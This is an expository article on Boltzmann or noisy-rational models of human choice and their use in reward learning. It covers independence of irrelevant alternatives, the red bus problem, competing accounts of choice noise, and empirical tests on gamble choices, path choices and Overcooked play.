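# Noisy-rational models of human choice as engineering assumption and as claim about people

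## The noisy-rational model and how rewards are inferred from it

The noisy-rational (or Boltzmann-rational) model is a mathematical rule that relates what a person wants to what they choose. It predicts that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The odds of choosing the better of two options rise exponentially with the difference in quality, but every option has some chance of being chosen. Economists and psychologists use the model to describe choices, while machine learning researchers mostly use it to infer what people want from their choices.

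Working backwards in this way is called reward learning. It means using human behaviour or feedback to infer a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or action and stands for what the person wants. When the data are demonstrations of a task, it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a known reward function to good behaviour. Reward learning is useful because reward functions can be hard to write down. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of putting a peg into a hole using camera images, and notes that people can simply show a machine how to walk or drive. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which inferred travellers' route preferences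 from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A driver who takes the long way home may like the scenery or may have missed a turn. To judge which is more likely, an observer needs some idea of how often drivers miss turns.

### The formula and what β does

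Write R(c) for the reward of option c. The model is then

P(c) ∝ exp(β × R(c)),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": to get the actual probability, divide by the sum of the same expression over all the options on offer. The number β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how strongly choices follow reward.

Take two options, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and let β be 1. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so the person picks A with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%, and B with probability 27%. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip. At β = 3 the person picks A 95% of the time, and for very large β almost always. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, since only the difference between them matters. The model therefore assumes that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. With β at 1, if one option's reward is 5 lower than the other's, the person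 picks it less than 1% of the time.

Now suppose an observer sees the person's choices but does not know the rewards. The observer considers only two hypotheses, "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", and starts out thinking they are equally likely. The person picks A, which has a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. Using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The observer is then 73% confident that A is better.

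Each independent choice of A multiplies the odds by exp(β), here 2.72, and each choice of B divides them by the same factor. Three choices of A give odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. Two choices of A and one of B give 73%, the same as a single choice of A. With β = 3, a single choice of A multiplies the odds by exp(3), or about 20, and so is enough to reach 95%.

So β determines how strong the evidence from one choice is, and assuming the wrong value can seriously mislead an observer. Suppose an observer assumes β = 3 for a person whose true β is 1. If A is the better option, the person still picks B 27% of the time, and if B is the first choice the observer sees, the observer becomes 95% sure that B is better.

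Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the same update for any set of options and any collection of candidate reward functions. They note that the full calculation is often intractable, so many systems compute only the best-fitting reward function. They also describe the limit of very large β, where a choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. Under hard constraints, one mistaken choice permanently rules out the true reward function, whereas with a finite β it only makes that function less probable.

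### Only the product of β and the reward scale shows in choices

Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B with β = 3 give a 95% probability of choosing A, as do rewards of 3 and 0 with β = 1. Because the formula contains β and R only as a product, no number of observed choices can determine them separately. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this a duality between β and the reward scale and concludes that a claim about the right value of β has no meaning until the reward scale is fixed.

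In the Bayesian example, β had a meaning because both hypotheses fixed the gap between the options at 1. If the observer had also allowed "A is better by 3", they could not have told whether a long run of choices of A came from a careful person with a mild preference or a careless one with a strong preference. If the same reward function lies behind two kinds of choice, the observer can still infer the ratio of their β values, for example that somebody is twice as reliable when comparing two finished results as when steering a robot arm by hand.

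### From single choices to sequences: three models under one name

Most behaviour of interest is a series of choices, each of which changes what is possible next. The standard description, a Markov decision process, has states (the situations a person can be in), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

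When choices come in sequences, papers differ on what the formula scores. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents two common options, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list another among the field's standard models.

One version of the model treats the person as choosing a complete trajectory from all possible trajectories, with probability proportional to exp(β × return). *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) calls this version Boltzmann rationality.

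Another version scores single actions by their optimal action value, usually written Q*(s, a), which is the return a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. The probability of the action is proportional to exp(β × Q*(s, a)). Skalse and Abate call this rule Boltzmann rationality in their 2023 paper, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a form of noisy optimality. Oddly, the rule assumes that the person makes errors at every step but values each action as if no errors would follow.

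The maximum causal entropy model removes that oddity. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and in this model the person's policy maximises expected return plus a bonus for the entropy of the action choice in each state. The resulting policy again has the exponential form, but with "soft" action values that account for the person's later randomness. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers one justification, that people with limited powers of reasoning tend to avoid plans in which a small slip has bad consequences, even where a perfect agent would choose them.

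Two toy problems show that the differences matter. In the first, a walker can go left, which ends the trip, or right, which leads to a second fork with two exits. All three routes have the same return. In the second, which Gleave and Toyer adapt from Brian Ziebart's thesis, a walker can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The figures below come from simple arithmetic with β = 1 and no discounting.

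| Model | Probability of going left at the fork | Probability of taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | 33% | 33% |
| Optimal action values | 50% | practically 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 33% | practically 0 |

At the fork, the trajectory model gives each of the three equally good routes a probability of one third. The action-value model splits probability evenly between the two equally good actions, so each exit on the right gets only a quarter. Rawat and Rust list it as a known defect of the action-value model that paths with fewer branches get more probability although they are no better. The causal entropy model gives the same probabilities as the trajectory model, and Gleave and Toyer prove that the two always match when actions have deterministic outcomes.

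The trajectory and action-value models differ when outcomes are random. The trajectory model weights the lucky run through the shortcut by its high return and gives almost no weight to the unlucky run, as though the walker could choose between them. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a built-in tendency to seek risk, and it also affects inference. Suppose an observer watches ten trips along the safe path and wants to know whether the penalty for the bad ending is 100 or only 1. Under the action-value model, the ten trips shift the odds towards 100 by a factor of about 23. Under the trajectory model, the factor is about 1.6, so the observer learns very little about the danger.

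In what follows, "noisy-rational model" means the general rule. Where a result depends on the version, the text names the version.

### Where the formula came from

The formula predates reward learning by half a century. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used its two-option form in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into rankings. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the general form by assuming that the ratio of the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available, a condition now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Daniel McFadden brought the formula into economics in 1973, deriving it from random utility models. In these models people always choose what is best for them, but their choices look random to an observer who cannot see everything that matters to them. John Rust extended this to sequences of decisions in 1987.

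Inverse reinforcement learning began in 2000 with a paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. That assumption works badly for real demonstrations, which are noisy. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to use the action-value version of the noisy-rational model to infer a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the trajectory version. In 2010 Ziebart and co-workers replaced it with causal entropy, which does not have the trajectory version's bias towards risk.

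Rawat and Rust show that this last model is mathematically almost the same as the one economists had been using since the 1980s, but the interpretations of randomness differ a good deal. Economists attribute it to the observer's ignorance. In Ramachandran and Amir's model it comes from the person's error, and in the causal entropy model the person behaves as if randomising had value in itself.

Jeon and colleagues then extended the formula from demonstrations to nearly every signal a person can give a machine. Their method requires the set of options the person chose from, which may be only implicit, and a "grounding", which maps each option to what the robot would do as a result. They also offer a maximum-entropy argument for the exponential form, based on people who settle for nearly the best option.

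Pressing a robot's off switch has no reward in itself, but it leads to a trajectory in which the robot stops where it is instead of the one it was about to follow. The press is therefore evidence that stopping was better, and the strength of that evidence follows from the formula with β. Spoken instructions, physical corrections and praise can be treated the same way, and so can the state of a room. If a carpet lies on the shortest way across and nobody has walked on it, the people who live there probably wanted it kept clean.

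Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of signal. They acknowledge that when the set of options is implicit, the designer has to guess it, and that a wrong guess can worsen the inference about the reward.

### Two readings of the same formula

People who write down this formula may be doing either of two things, and the difference decides what evidence is relevant.

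On the descriptive reading, the formula is a claim about how people choose, tested by how well it fits their behaviour. But for one fixed set of options, the model can perfectly fit any pattern of choices that gives every option some probability, because setting each option's reward to the logarithm of its observed frequency, with β at 1, reproduces those frequencies. Rawat and Rust make this point about policies, and *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* makes it about trajectories. Evidence against the claim can therefore come only from cases where the rewards are constrained by something other than the choices being fitted. An experimenter can pay known sums of money, or can add and remove options while the rewards of the others stay the same, which tests IIA. It counts against the claim if people's errors do not shrink as the stakes grow, or if adding a third option changes the ratio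 between the probabilities of choosing the first two.

The design reading asks for less. Here the formula is an assumption that an engineer builds into a system, and the test is how well the system then works. A mismatch with human behaviour does not count against it on its own. What counts is a system that infers the wrong reward function and acts badly as a result, or one that does worse than the same system with a different model of the person. (Pitis is concerned with something else again, the formula as a rule for the machine's own actions, which involves no assumption about people.)

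How accurately the model must describe people when it is used as an engineering assumption depends on the system's purpose, and Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes. If the aim is imitation, it does not much matter whether the learned reward function matches the demonstrator's real intentions, so long as it helps the machine copy the behaviour. If the aim is to find out what somebody wants, the reward function has to be right, or close enough for the system's use of it. Skalse and Abate write with the second aim in mind. They assume that the standard models are false of people and that no realistic model will be free of error outside narrow domains. They try to work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward function goes wrong.

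## What the model asserts as a claim about people

As a description of people, the noisy-rational model predicts how choices change with the rewards and with the menu (the set of options on offer).

Take the probability of one option and divide it by the probability of another. The sum in the formula is the same for both, so it cancels and leaves

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (R(a) − R(b))).

The model claims that the ratio between a person's probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. This is Luce's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose a customer picks tea 75% of the time and coffee 25% when a café has nothing else. The café then adds milk, and the customer picks it 20% of the time. Tea and coffee must keep their ratio of three to one, so they have to fall to 60% and 20%. If milk replaces only tea, so that coffee stays at 25%, the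 model is wrong about this customer.

In the model, only the difference in reward matters, so if reward were simply money, a person would choose £2 over £1 exactly as reliably as £102 over £101. The model also allows reward to grow more slowly than money, but a single set of rewards must still fit every pair of options. If a person chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1 and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, they must choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1.

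The model also limits the average loss from mistakes, because larger mistakes are rarer. With β at 1 and two options, the average loss is 0.27 if one option is worse by 1, 0.24 if it is worse by 2 (a 12% error rate) and 0.07 if it is worse by 4 (under 2%). The average loss peaks at about 0.28, when the gap is about 1.3. So if the model is true and β stays the same, people choosing between two options lose little on average through mistakes, however large the gap.

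Errors also have no systematic direction. A better option is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one, so the option a person picks most often from a menu is the best one on it. Pitis calls this a minimal condition of rationality, though he proposes it as a rule for artificial agents and does not claim that people obey it. Two equally good options are equally likely to be chosen, regardless of their order on the list. The model therefore cannot represent a mistake that someone makes more often than not. If a person wants to save but spends their whole pay in most months, an observer using the model will conclude that they prefer spending.

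### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to IIA goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960. In the usual version, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a blue bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour, which the commuter does not care about. Under IIA, the ratio of driving to taking the blue bus must stay at one to one. Since the two buses are equally good, the commuter should now choose each of the three options a third of the time. Driving therefore falls from 50% to 33%, even though the red bus gives the commuter no new reason to leave the car at home.

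Matějka and McKay point out in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, using a train in place of the car, that it would be more natural for the car to keep its 50% and for the buses to get 25% each. But the ratio of car to blue bus would then change from one to one to two to one, which violates IIA. An observer who fitted the model with β = 1 would infer from the old choices that the car and the blue bus were equally good, and from the new choices that the car was better than either bus by 0.69 (the logarithm of 2).

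The distortion grows with the number of duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91%.

Replacing the exponential with another function does not solve the problem. If three options are equally good and each has independent noise of the same kind, each must be chosen a third of the time by symmetry. To get 50/25/25, the two buses have to share their noise, so that on a day when the commuter feels like taking one bus, they feel like taking the other too.

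Counting the two buses as one option works for exact duplicates, but a bus and a tram are only partly alike. McFadden's nested logit model of 1978 handles partial similarity by sorting options into groups, with IIA holding inside each group. An extra parameter sets how much of an option's probability comes from others in its group rather than from outside options. In the bus example, the car's probability is 33%, as before, at one extreme of this parameter, 41% at the halfway setting, and 50% at the other extreme. The drawback is that the modeller has to choose the groups in advance.

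### Why choices between two options test so little

With only two options, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is trivially true because there is no third option to affect the ratio of their choice probabilities. Pitis notes that any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies IIA in that case. The exponential form is necessary only with three or more options.

Write ψ(d) for the odds of choosing an option over another that is worse by d. Put A, B and C on the same menu, with A better than B by d₁ and B better than C by d₂. The ratio of P(A) to P(C) equals the ratio of P(A) to P(B) times the ratio of P(B) to P(C), so

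ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂).

The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β.

Suppose that the probability of picking the better of two options follows a normal curve, so that people pick it 84.1% of the time when the gap in value is 1 and 97.7% of the time when the gap is 2. These percentages correspond to odds of about 5.3 and 43. Now put three options on one menu, each better than the next by 1. If each gap of 1 still gives odds of 5.3, the odds of picking the best over the worst must be 5.3 × 5.3, or about 28, instead of the 43 that the normal curve gives for a gap of 2. A person could therefore follow the normal curve when choosing between any two options and still not follow it on the longer menu.

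Data on many pairs can test the model to some extent, because it requires the odds to multiply from one pair to the next. But rival models make very similar predictions. If somebody prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the noisy-rational model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. A model with normally distributed noise, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, predicts 89%. A threshold model that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in 1969 predicts 86%. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reports that all three models fit Dawkins's paired comparisons very well.

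Choices between pairs of options are more informative when some of the options are similar. Suppose two flats in the same building are identical except that one is slightly cheaper, and a tenant picks the cheaper one 95% of the time. The tenant is indifferent between the more expensive one and a very different flat across town. The noisy-rational model implies that they will also pick the cheaper flat over the one across town 95% of the time, though a small saving seems unlikely to have such a large effect on that choice.

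Under strong transitivity, if people usually choose A over B and B over C, the probability that they choose A over C must be at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. Every model in which choice probability depends only on a difference in reward has this property. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of observed cases in which strong transitivity fails but a weaker version holds. Choices between pairs alone can therefore count against the model, though they can do little to distinguish the exponential from other increasing functions.

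### What kind of noise gives the formula

Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value for a person, that random noise is added to this value at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the highest total. With a particular distribution of noise, this produces the noisy-rational model.

The noise that produces IIA follows the Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution, for which the probability that the noise is below x is exp(−exp(−(ax + b))), where a is positive and plays the role of β. It looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, and statisticians use it to describe the largest of many random draws. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley had already shown that Gumbel noise leads to IIA. Yellott proved that no other distribution does, given at least three options and noise that is independent and identically distributed across them. If only pairs are available,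 other distributions produce the same choices, although Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on the alternative he discusses.

Within Thurstone's framework, anyone who asserts independence of irrelevant alternatives also asserts that the noise has one particular shape. Matějka and McKay write that there is no clear economic or psychological justification for that shape.

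Yellott offers a partial justification for Gumbel noise. Suppose a person can choose one drink from a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk, or one from a table holding ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that they should be equally likely to choose coffee in both cases. Yellott proves that among models with independent noise, only the Gumbel has this property for every number of copies. The condition is weaker than IIA and seems easier to accept. It applies only to menus on which every option has the same number of copies, whereas in the bus example only one option has a duplicate. But if the noise is independent, accepting the condition for the drinks means accepting a probability of one third for each option in the bus example.

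Yellott notes that the noise distribution cannot be identified from choices without assuming independence. This assumption also limits what a violation of IIA can show. If the commuter keeps driving half the time after the red bus arrives, that rules out independent Gumbel noise, but it is still possible that every morning the commuter picks the option they value most.

### Three accounts of where the noise comes from

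Yellott's theorem gives the shape of the noise but not its cause. The simplest explanation is error. The person prefers A but ends up with B because their hand slips or they misread the label. On this account, R measures how good each option is for them, and every choice of the worse option is a loss.

McFadden and Rust explained the apparent randomness of choice by tastes that the observer cannot see. The total reward of option a is R(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for everything that matters to the person on that occasion but is missing from the observer's data, such as whether they feel like soup that day. The person knows ε and picks the option with the highest total reward. Rawat and Rust show that if the ε terms are independent Gumbel draws, the observer sees exactly the probabilities in the formula.

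Matějka and McKay derive the formula from the cost of paying attention. In their model, a person does not know how good the options are but can find out more before choosing. Learning costs λ per unit of information, roughly a fixed price for each yes-or-no question. The person is free to decide what to ask and when to stop, and then takes the option that looks best. Matějka and McKay prove that the best way of doing this leads to

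P(i) ∝ P⁰(i) × exp(v(i)/λ),

where v(i) is the true payoff of option i and P⁰(i) is how often the person would choose it on average, given only what they knew at the start. If the options look the same beforehand, the P⁰ terms are equal and drop out, which leaves the noisy-rational model with β = 1/λ. This gives a reason for errors to become rarer at higher stakes, since there is more to gain from checking. When some options look better than others from the start, the person leans towards them whatever their true payoffs, and the plain formula no longer holds.

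The attention model also makes sensible predictions about the buses. A person who knows beforehand that two buses are equally fast treats them as a single option, so adding the second bus doesn't make them less likely to take the train. If they know that exactly one bus is fast and that only the fast one is better than the train, they use all their attention to find out which bus is fast and never take the train.

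Adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Matějka and McKay give an example with a safe option that always pays ½ and a risky one that pays 1 in an unlikely situation and 0 otherwise. A person offered these two takes the safe option without finding out which situation they are in. If there is also a third option that pays a large amount in the likely situation and loses the same amount in the unlikely one, it becomes worthwhile to find out, and a person who learns they are in the unlikely situation may take the risky option they used to ignore. No random utility model allows this, because in such models a new option can only take probability away from the others.

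An experimenter can sometimes distinguish inattention from unobserved tastes, mainly by changing what people know before they choose. This is much harder if that knowledge stays fixed. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given set of prior beliefs, inattention can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model that adds noise to fixed values, provided the modeller can choose a suitable measure of information cost.

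### The same choices can support opposite advice

It is even harder to tell whether a person's choices vary because of error or unseen tastes. Both explanations give the same probability for every option on every menu, so they fit any record of independent choices equally well, however long it is. But what would help the person depends on which explanation is right.

The person in the earlier example picks A 73% of the time and B 27%, with R(A) = 1, R(B) = 0 and β = 1. Suppose somebody offers to choose for them and always give them A.

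If the noise is error, the person currently gets 1 on 73% of occasions and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.73. With A guaranteed, they get 1 every time, so the guarantee is worth about 0.27 to them.

If the noise is unseen taste, the person picks B only when they want it more. Rawat and Rust give the average value of free choice in this model as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the rewards, assuming the ε terms average zero. Here that is ln(e + 1), or about 1.31. A guaranteed A is worth only 1, because ε(A) then averages zero. The offer would therefore leave the person about 0.31 worse off. On the days when they choose B, ε(B) averages 1.31, which more than makes up for B's lower reward in the observer's data.

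The disagreement grows with the length of the menu. If the noise is error, removing nine of ten options with equal rewards does no harm. If it is unseen taste, the full menu is worth 2.3 more than any single option, because the person can choose whichever suits their mood. The same formula values the arrival of the red bus at 0.41, because it gives each bus its own independent ε, which is absurd for a commuter who does not care about colour. When IIA does not hold, the model can be wrong about how much people gain from having options as well as which ones they will choose.

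The attention account leads to different advice again. Suppose A and B look identical beforehand, each is equally likely to be the one worth 1, and λ is 1. The person finds the better option 73% of the time, and the effort of attending lowers their payoff by 0.11, which leaves them with 0.62 on average. Always supplying A would give them only 0.5 on average. Telling them which option is better would give them 1.

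Other evidence might separate error from taste, such as whether the person accepts a free swap immediately after choosing B. If B was a slip and each decision carries a fresh risk of error, they will switch to A 73% of the time, whereas if they had a craving for B they will keep it. But this test works only if tastes last longer than slips. Rust's model draws new tastes at every decision, so under that model the swap could not distinguish the two. Rawat and Rust call this independence restrictive and say that modellers assume it to make the computation manageable.

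People can also be asked for the worst option instead of the best. Luce found in 1959 that if people pick the option with the highest noisy value as best and the one with the lowest as worst, their answers cannot satisfy IIA in both tasks, except in the trivial case where all options are equally likely to be chosen. Yellott traces this to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution, which is no longer Gumbel when reversed. He adds that the conflict disappears if people reverse only the fixed values, not the noise.

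Consider three options with rewards 1, 0 and 0, and β = 1. If the noise is part of how much the person likes each option, they will name the best one as the worst about 11% of the time. If the noise enters when they act on their ranking, the figure is about 16%. An experiment could detect this difference, but it would not separate a passing taste from a misjudgement of value, since both affect the valuation before the person acts on it.

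### What a good fit would establish

If a group of people passed all of these tests, with known stakes, menus of different lengths and some near-duplicate options, an experimenter could estimate the rewards from a few menus and predict how often people would choose each option from new menus. The predictions would work equally well whether the noise was error, taste or inattention, as long as it stayed the same.

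Whether the 27% of choices that go to B are mistakes matters to anyone who wants to act on people's behalf. Treating them as mistakes is a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's error or true preference that behaviour alone cannot establish. In this example, taking the choice away does good if the assumption is right and harm if it is wrong. A better fit, or a million more choices of the same kind, would not help to settle which it is.

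A good fit would also not show that the fitted reward function R is what people want. The model is one possible planner, meaning one way of turning a reward function into behaviour, including errors and biases. A different planner with a different reward function could produce the same choices. The fitted rewards have their usual meaning only if the option people choose most often is the best one for them, and the experimenter needs grounds for believing this before fitting the model.

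## How well the claim fits observed behaviour

Experimenters have tested IIA for decades by adding an option to a menu, and they have found several regular ways in which this changes the ratio between the existing options' choice probabilities.

Suppose flat hunters split evenly between a cheap flat with a long commute and an expensive one near the office, and an agent then lists a third flat. In the similarity effect, as in the red bus example, the new flat is much like the cheap one and draws most of its tenants from it, while the expensive flat keeps nearly all of its own. In the attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982, the new flat costs slightly more than the cheap one and is also further out. Almost nobody takes it, but the cheap flat becomes more popular, apparently because it now beats another flat on both price and commute. In the compromise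 effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, the new flat is right next to the office and more expensive than the other two. The flat that used to be the most expensive is now in the middle of the range, and it becomes more popular relative to the cheap one.

All of these effects violate IIA, but the attraction effect is the hardest to accommodate in a model. A nested logit can handle similar flats, but no random utility model allows an extra flat to make the cheap one more popular. The effect may be less common than its fame suggests. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options instead of a table of numbers.

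### Pairs of gambles

The largest data sets on choice use menus of only two options, so they cannot test any of this, though they can test whether an option's value stays the same whatever the alternative is. The options are gambles whose payoffs and odds are set by the experimenter, so a modeller cannot pick whatever rewards fit the choices best.

Adding noise greatly improves predictions of these choices. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe an open competition to predict how often people choose each of two lotteries. They also compared some older theories on the problems where people knew all the odds and got no feedback, fitting most of the theories to 182 problems and testing them on 48 new ones. One was prospect theory, in which people distort payoffs and probabilities before weighing them up. A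 deterministic version had a mean squared error of 0.1406, equivalent to missing the observed share of choices by about 37 percentage points. A version with noise had an error of 0.0198, or about 14 points.

A model called BEAST did better still, with an error of 0.0100, though it was trained on a wider range of data. It combines the expected values of the lotteries with the chance of regretting the choice and four weaker tendencies. Some of its steps use information from both lotteries, so it doesn't give each lottery its own value.

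The competition had 270 problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced the choices13k data set, which has 13,006 problems and an average of 16 people per problem. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for language models that includes these gambles, lists 14,711 participants, all US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues compared families of theories on 9,831 of these problems. They trained neural networks to find the best member of each family, then tested that member on problems not used in training. If a family does badly in such a test, a poor choice of curve is unlikely to be the reason.

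One family of models is the noisy-rational model with expected utility as the reward. A network learns how much people value each sum of money. The model weights these values by their probabilities and puts each gamble's total into the exponential formula with a fitted β. It gave the higher probability to the gamble most people chose in 81.41% of problems, and with enough data it predicted choices better than every utility curve that earlier theorists had proposed. When the model also allowed for people distorting the probabilities, the figure rose to 82.33%.

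A broader family allows a gamble's value to be calculated by any rule, as long as the value doesn't depend on the other gamble. It therefore covers every noisy-rational model of these choices that gives each gamble a fixed reward. It predicted better than the narrower families, but the largest improvement came when Peterson and colleagues let the value of one gamble depend on the other. Accuracy then reached 84.81%. They conclude that context has a substantial effect on how people value gambles.

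This is strong evidence against the claim that the model describes how people choose, at least for gambles, because no reward function would make the model's predictions match the observed choices. The model's exponential form is unlikely to be the cause, since other noise curves make very similar predictions for choices between two options.

The size of the failure depends on the measure. An improvement of 3.4 percentage points in accuracy over expected utility is small, but the gap in mean squared error is much larger. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) reports an error of 0.0222 for the expected-utility version and 0.0114 for the strongest benchmark, so the typical prediction error falls from about 15 percentage points to 11. Part of both errors is sampling noise, which no model can predict, so the benchmark removes more than half of the avoidable error.

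Peterson and colleagues found that some of the largest discrepancies involved dominated gambles, where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. If the gap in value is small, the noisy-rational model predicts frequent mistakes, even though the right answer is obvious. Their own model, the mixture of theories, therefore handles these pairs separately, giving the worse gamble the same fitted probability of being chosen however large the gap.

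The payment rule makes it harder to compare people's choices with expected value. According to the task instructions in *SimBench*, workers received 10% of the outcome as a bonus, and no bonus if the outcome was negative. Someone who cared only about the bonus would treat every loss as zero, and could look reckless to an analyst who took the losses at face value. The rule doesn't explain the noisy-rational model's poor fit in Peterson's comparison, because the networks could learn that all losses had the same value.

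### What the better models cost

The mixture of theories has two utility curves and two probability curves. Two neural networks take both gambles as input and set how the curves are blended. The model's accuracy is 84.15%, close to that of the unrestricted network, and it needs less data. But Seror finds that it also fits much structureless variation, and that its predictions become much less accurate on an independent data set.

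Seror's own model replaces the utility curve with twelve simple rules, such as comparing the most likely outcomes. Each rule selects one gamble or neither. The rules have no parameters, so only their weights are fitted, and these depend on observable features of the two gambles. The model's error is 0.0117, almost as low as that of the mixture of theories, and it transfers well to the other data set. The model still uses the exponential formula, but now to set the weights of the rules.

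About half of the weight in Seror's model goes to rules that represent inattention. He considers this consistent with people paying little attention in online experiments. Some of the misfit may therefore come from inattentive participants, and people choosing a flat or a pension might behave differently.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for equations that balance accuracy against length. On choices13k, the search rediscovered expected utility at a complexity score of 14 and prospect theory at 30. The best equation, at 38, compared the two gambles asymmetrically and concentrated on the advantages of each.

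All of these models predict the choices of groups, and a group can violate the noisy-rational model even if every member obeys it. Suppose half of a group choose at random (β = 0) and the other half have a β of 3. When one option is better by 1, 73% of the group choose it, which corresponds to a β of about 0.98. When it is better by 2, 75% choose it, which corresponds to a β of only about 0.55. An analyst who pooled the data would conclude that the model was wrong, although it was true of every individual.

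People seem to differ. *To each their own theory* (2023) reports that almost every theory of risky choice it covers fits some subgroup best, and that the mixture of theories explains the most. But pooling their choices doesn't account for the whole failure. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted their model to individual participants and got an average error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. This advantage is much smaller than the one for groups, partly because single choices are so noisy.

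### Paths that resemble one another

When the options are movements, near-duplicates are common, since someone walking round a table could always have walked an inch further to the left. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether the similarity effect appears in this setting. In their online study, 40 people saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes around it, one on each side, and 47.5% of them chose the left route. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two extra routes of the same length on the right.

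Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding the two routes should lower the share choosing left to 23%, much as adding a red bus should lower the share who drive. The observed share choosing left was 41%.

Bobu and colleagues propose a correction, which they call LESS. It divides the exponential weight of each path by the density of similar paths around it:

p(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / density(path).

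Three routes that count as near-copies then share the weight of one route, so the model predicts that 47.5% of people will still go left. The correction needs one extra number, the distance over which paths count as similar. Bobu and colleagues calculate it from the paths themselves, without any human data. The designer also has to decide which features of a path matter for similarity. This is less work than sorting options into groups in advance, as a nested logit requires, but it still involves a judgement about how people see the options.

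The observed figure differed significantly from the noisy-rational prediction but not from the LESS prediction. But with only 37 people, not finding a difference is weak evidence that LESS is right. The test also treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from 40 people. A standard calculation that allows for uncertainty in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the noisy-rational model. The study is consistent with the older evidence on similarity, but it would not be convincing on its own.

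### Errors that repeat

The trajectory version of the model also implies that, if the reward and the current state are known, a person's past actions are irrelevant to what they will do next. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each detour as an independent error.

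Their alternative keeps the exponential but applies it to policies. A person has a policy with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return) and then follows it, so four days on route A are evidence of a policy that favours route A. The predicted probability of route A on the fifth day therefore rises, even though the reward function stays the same.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They used the game's objective as the reward, so they could not improve the noisy-rational model's fit by assuming that players wanted something else. In all three kitchens, that model predicted a player's next action no more accurately than random guessing. The policy version needed no human data in advance. It adapted to each player during a game of about three minutes and did almost as well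 as a model trained to imitate other people's recorded games.

The noisy-rational model's very poor result may be partly due to reaction time, which the model leaves out. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. The game runs at roughly seven steps a second, so in many of these cases the player may not yet have had time to react. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions, the noisy-rational model predicted better, though still worse than the other two.

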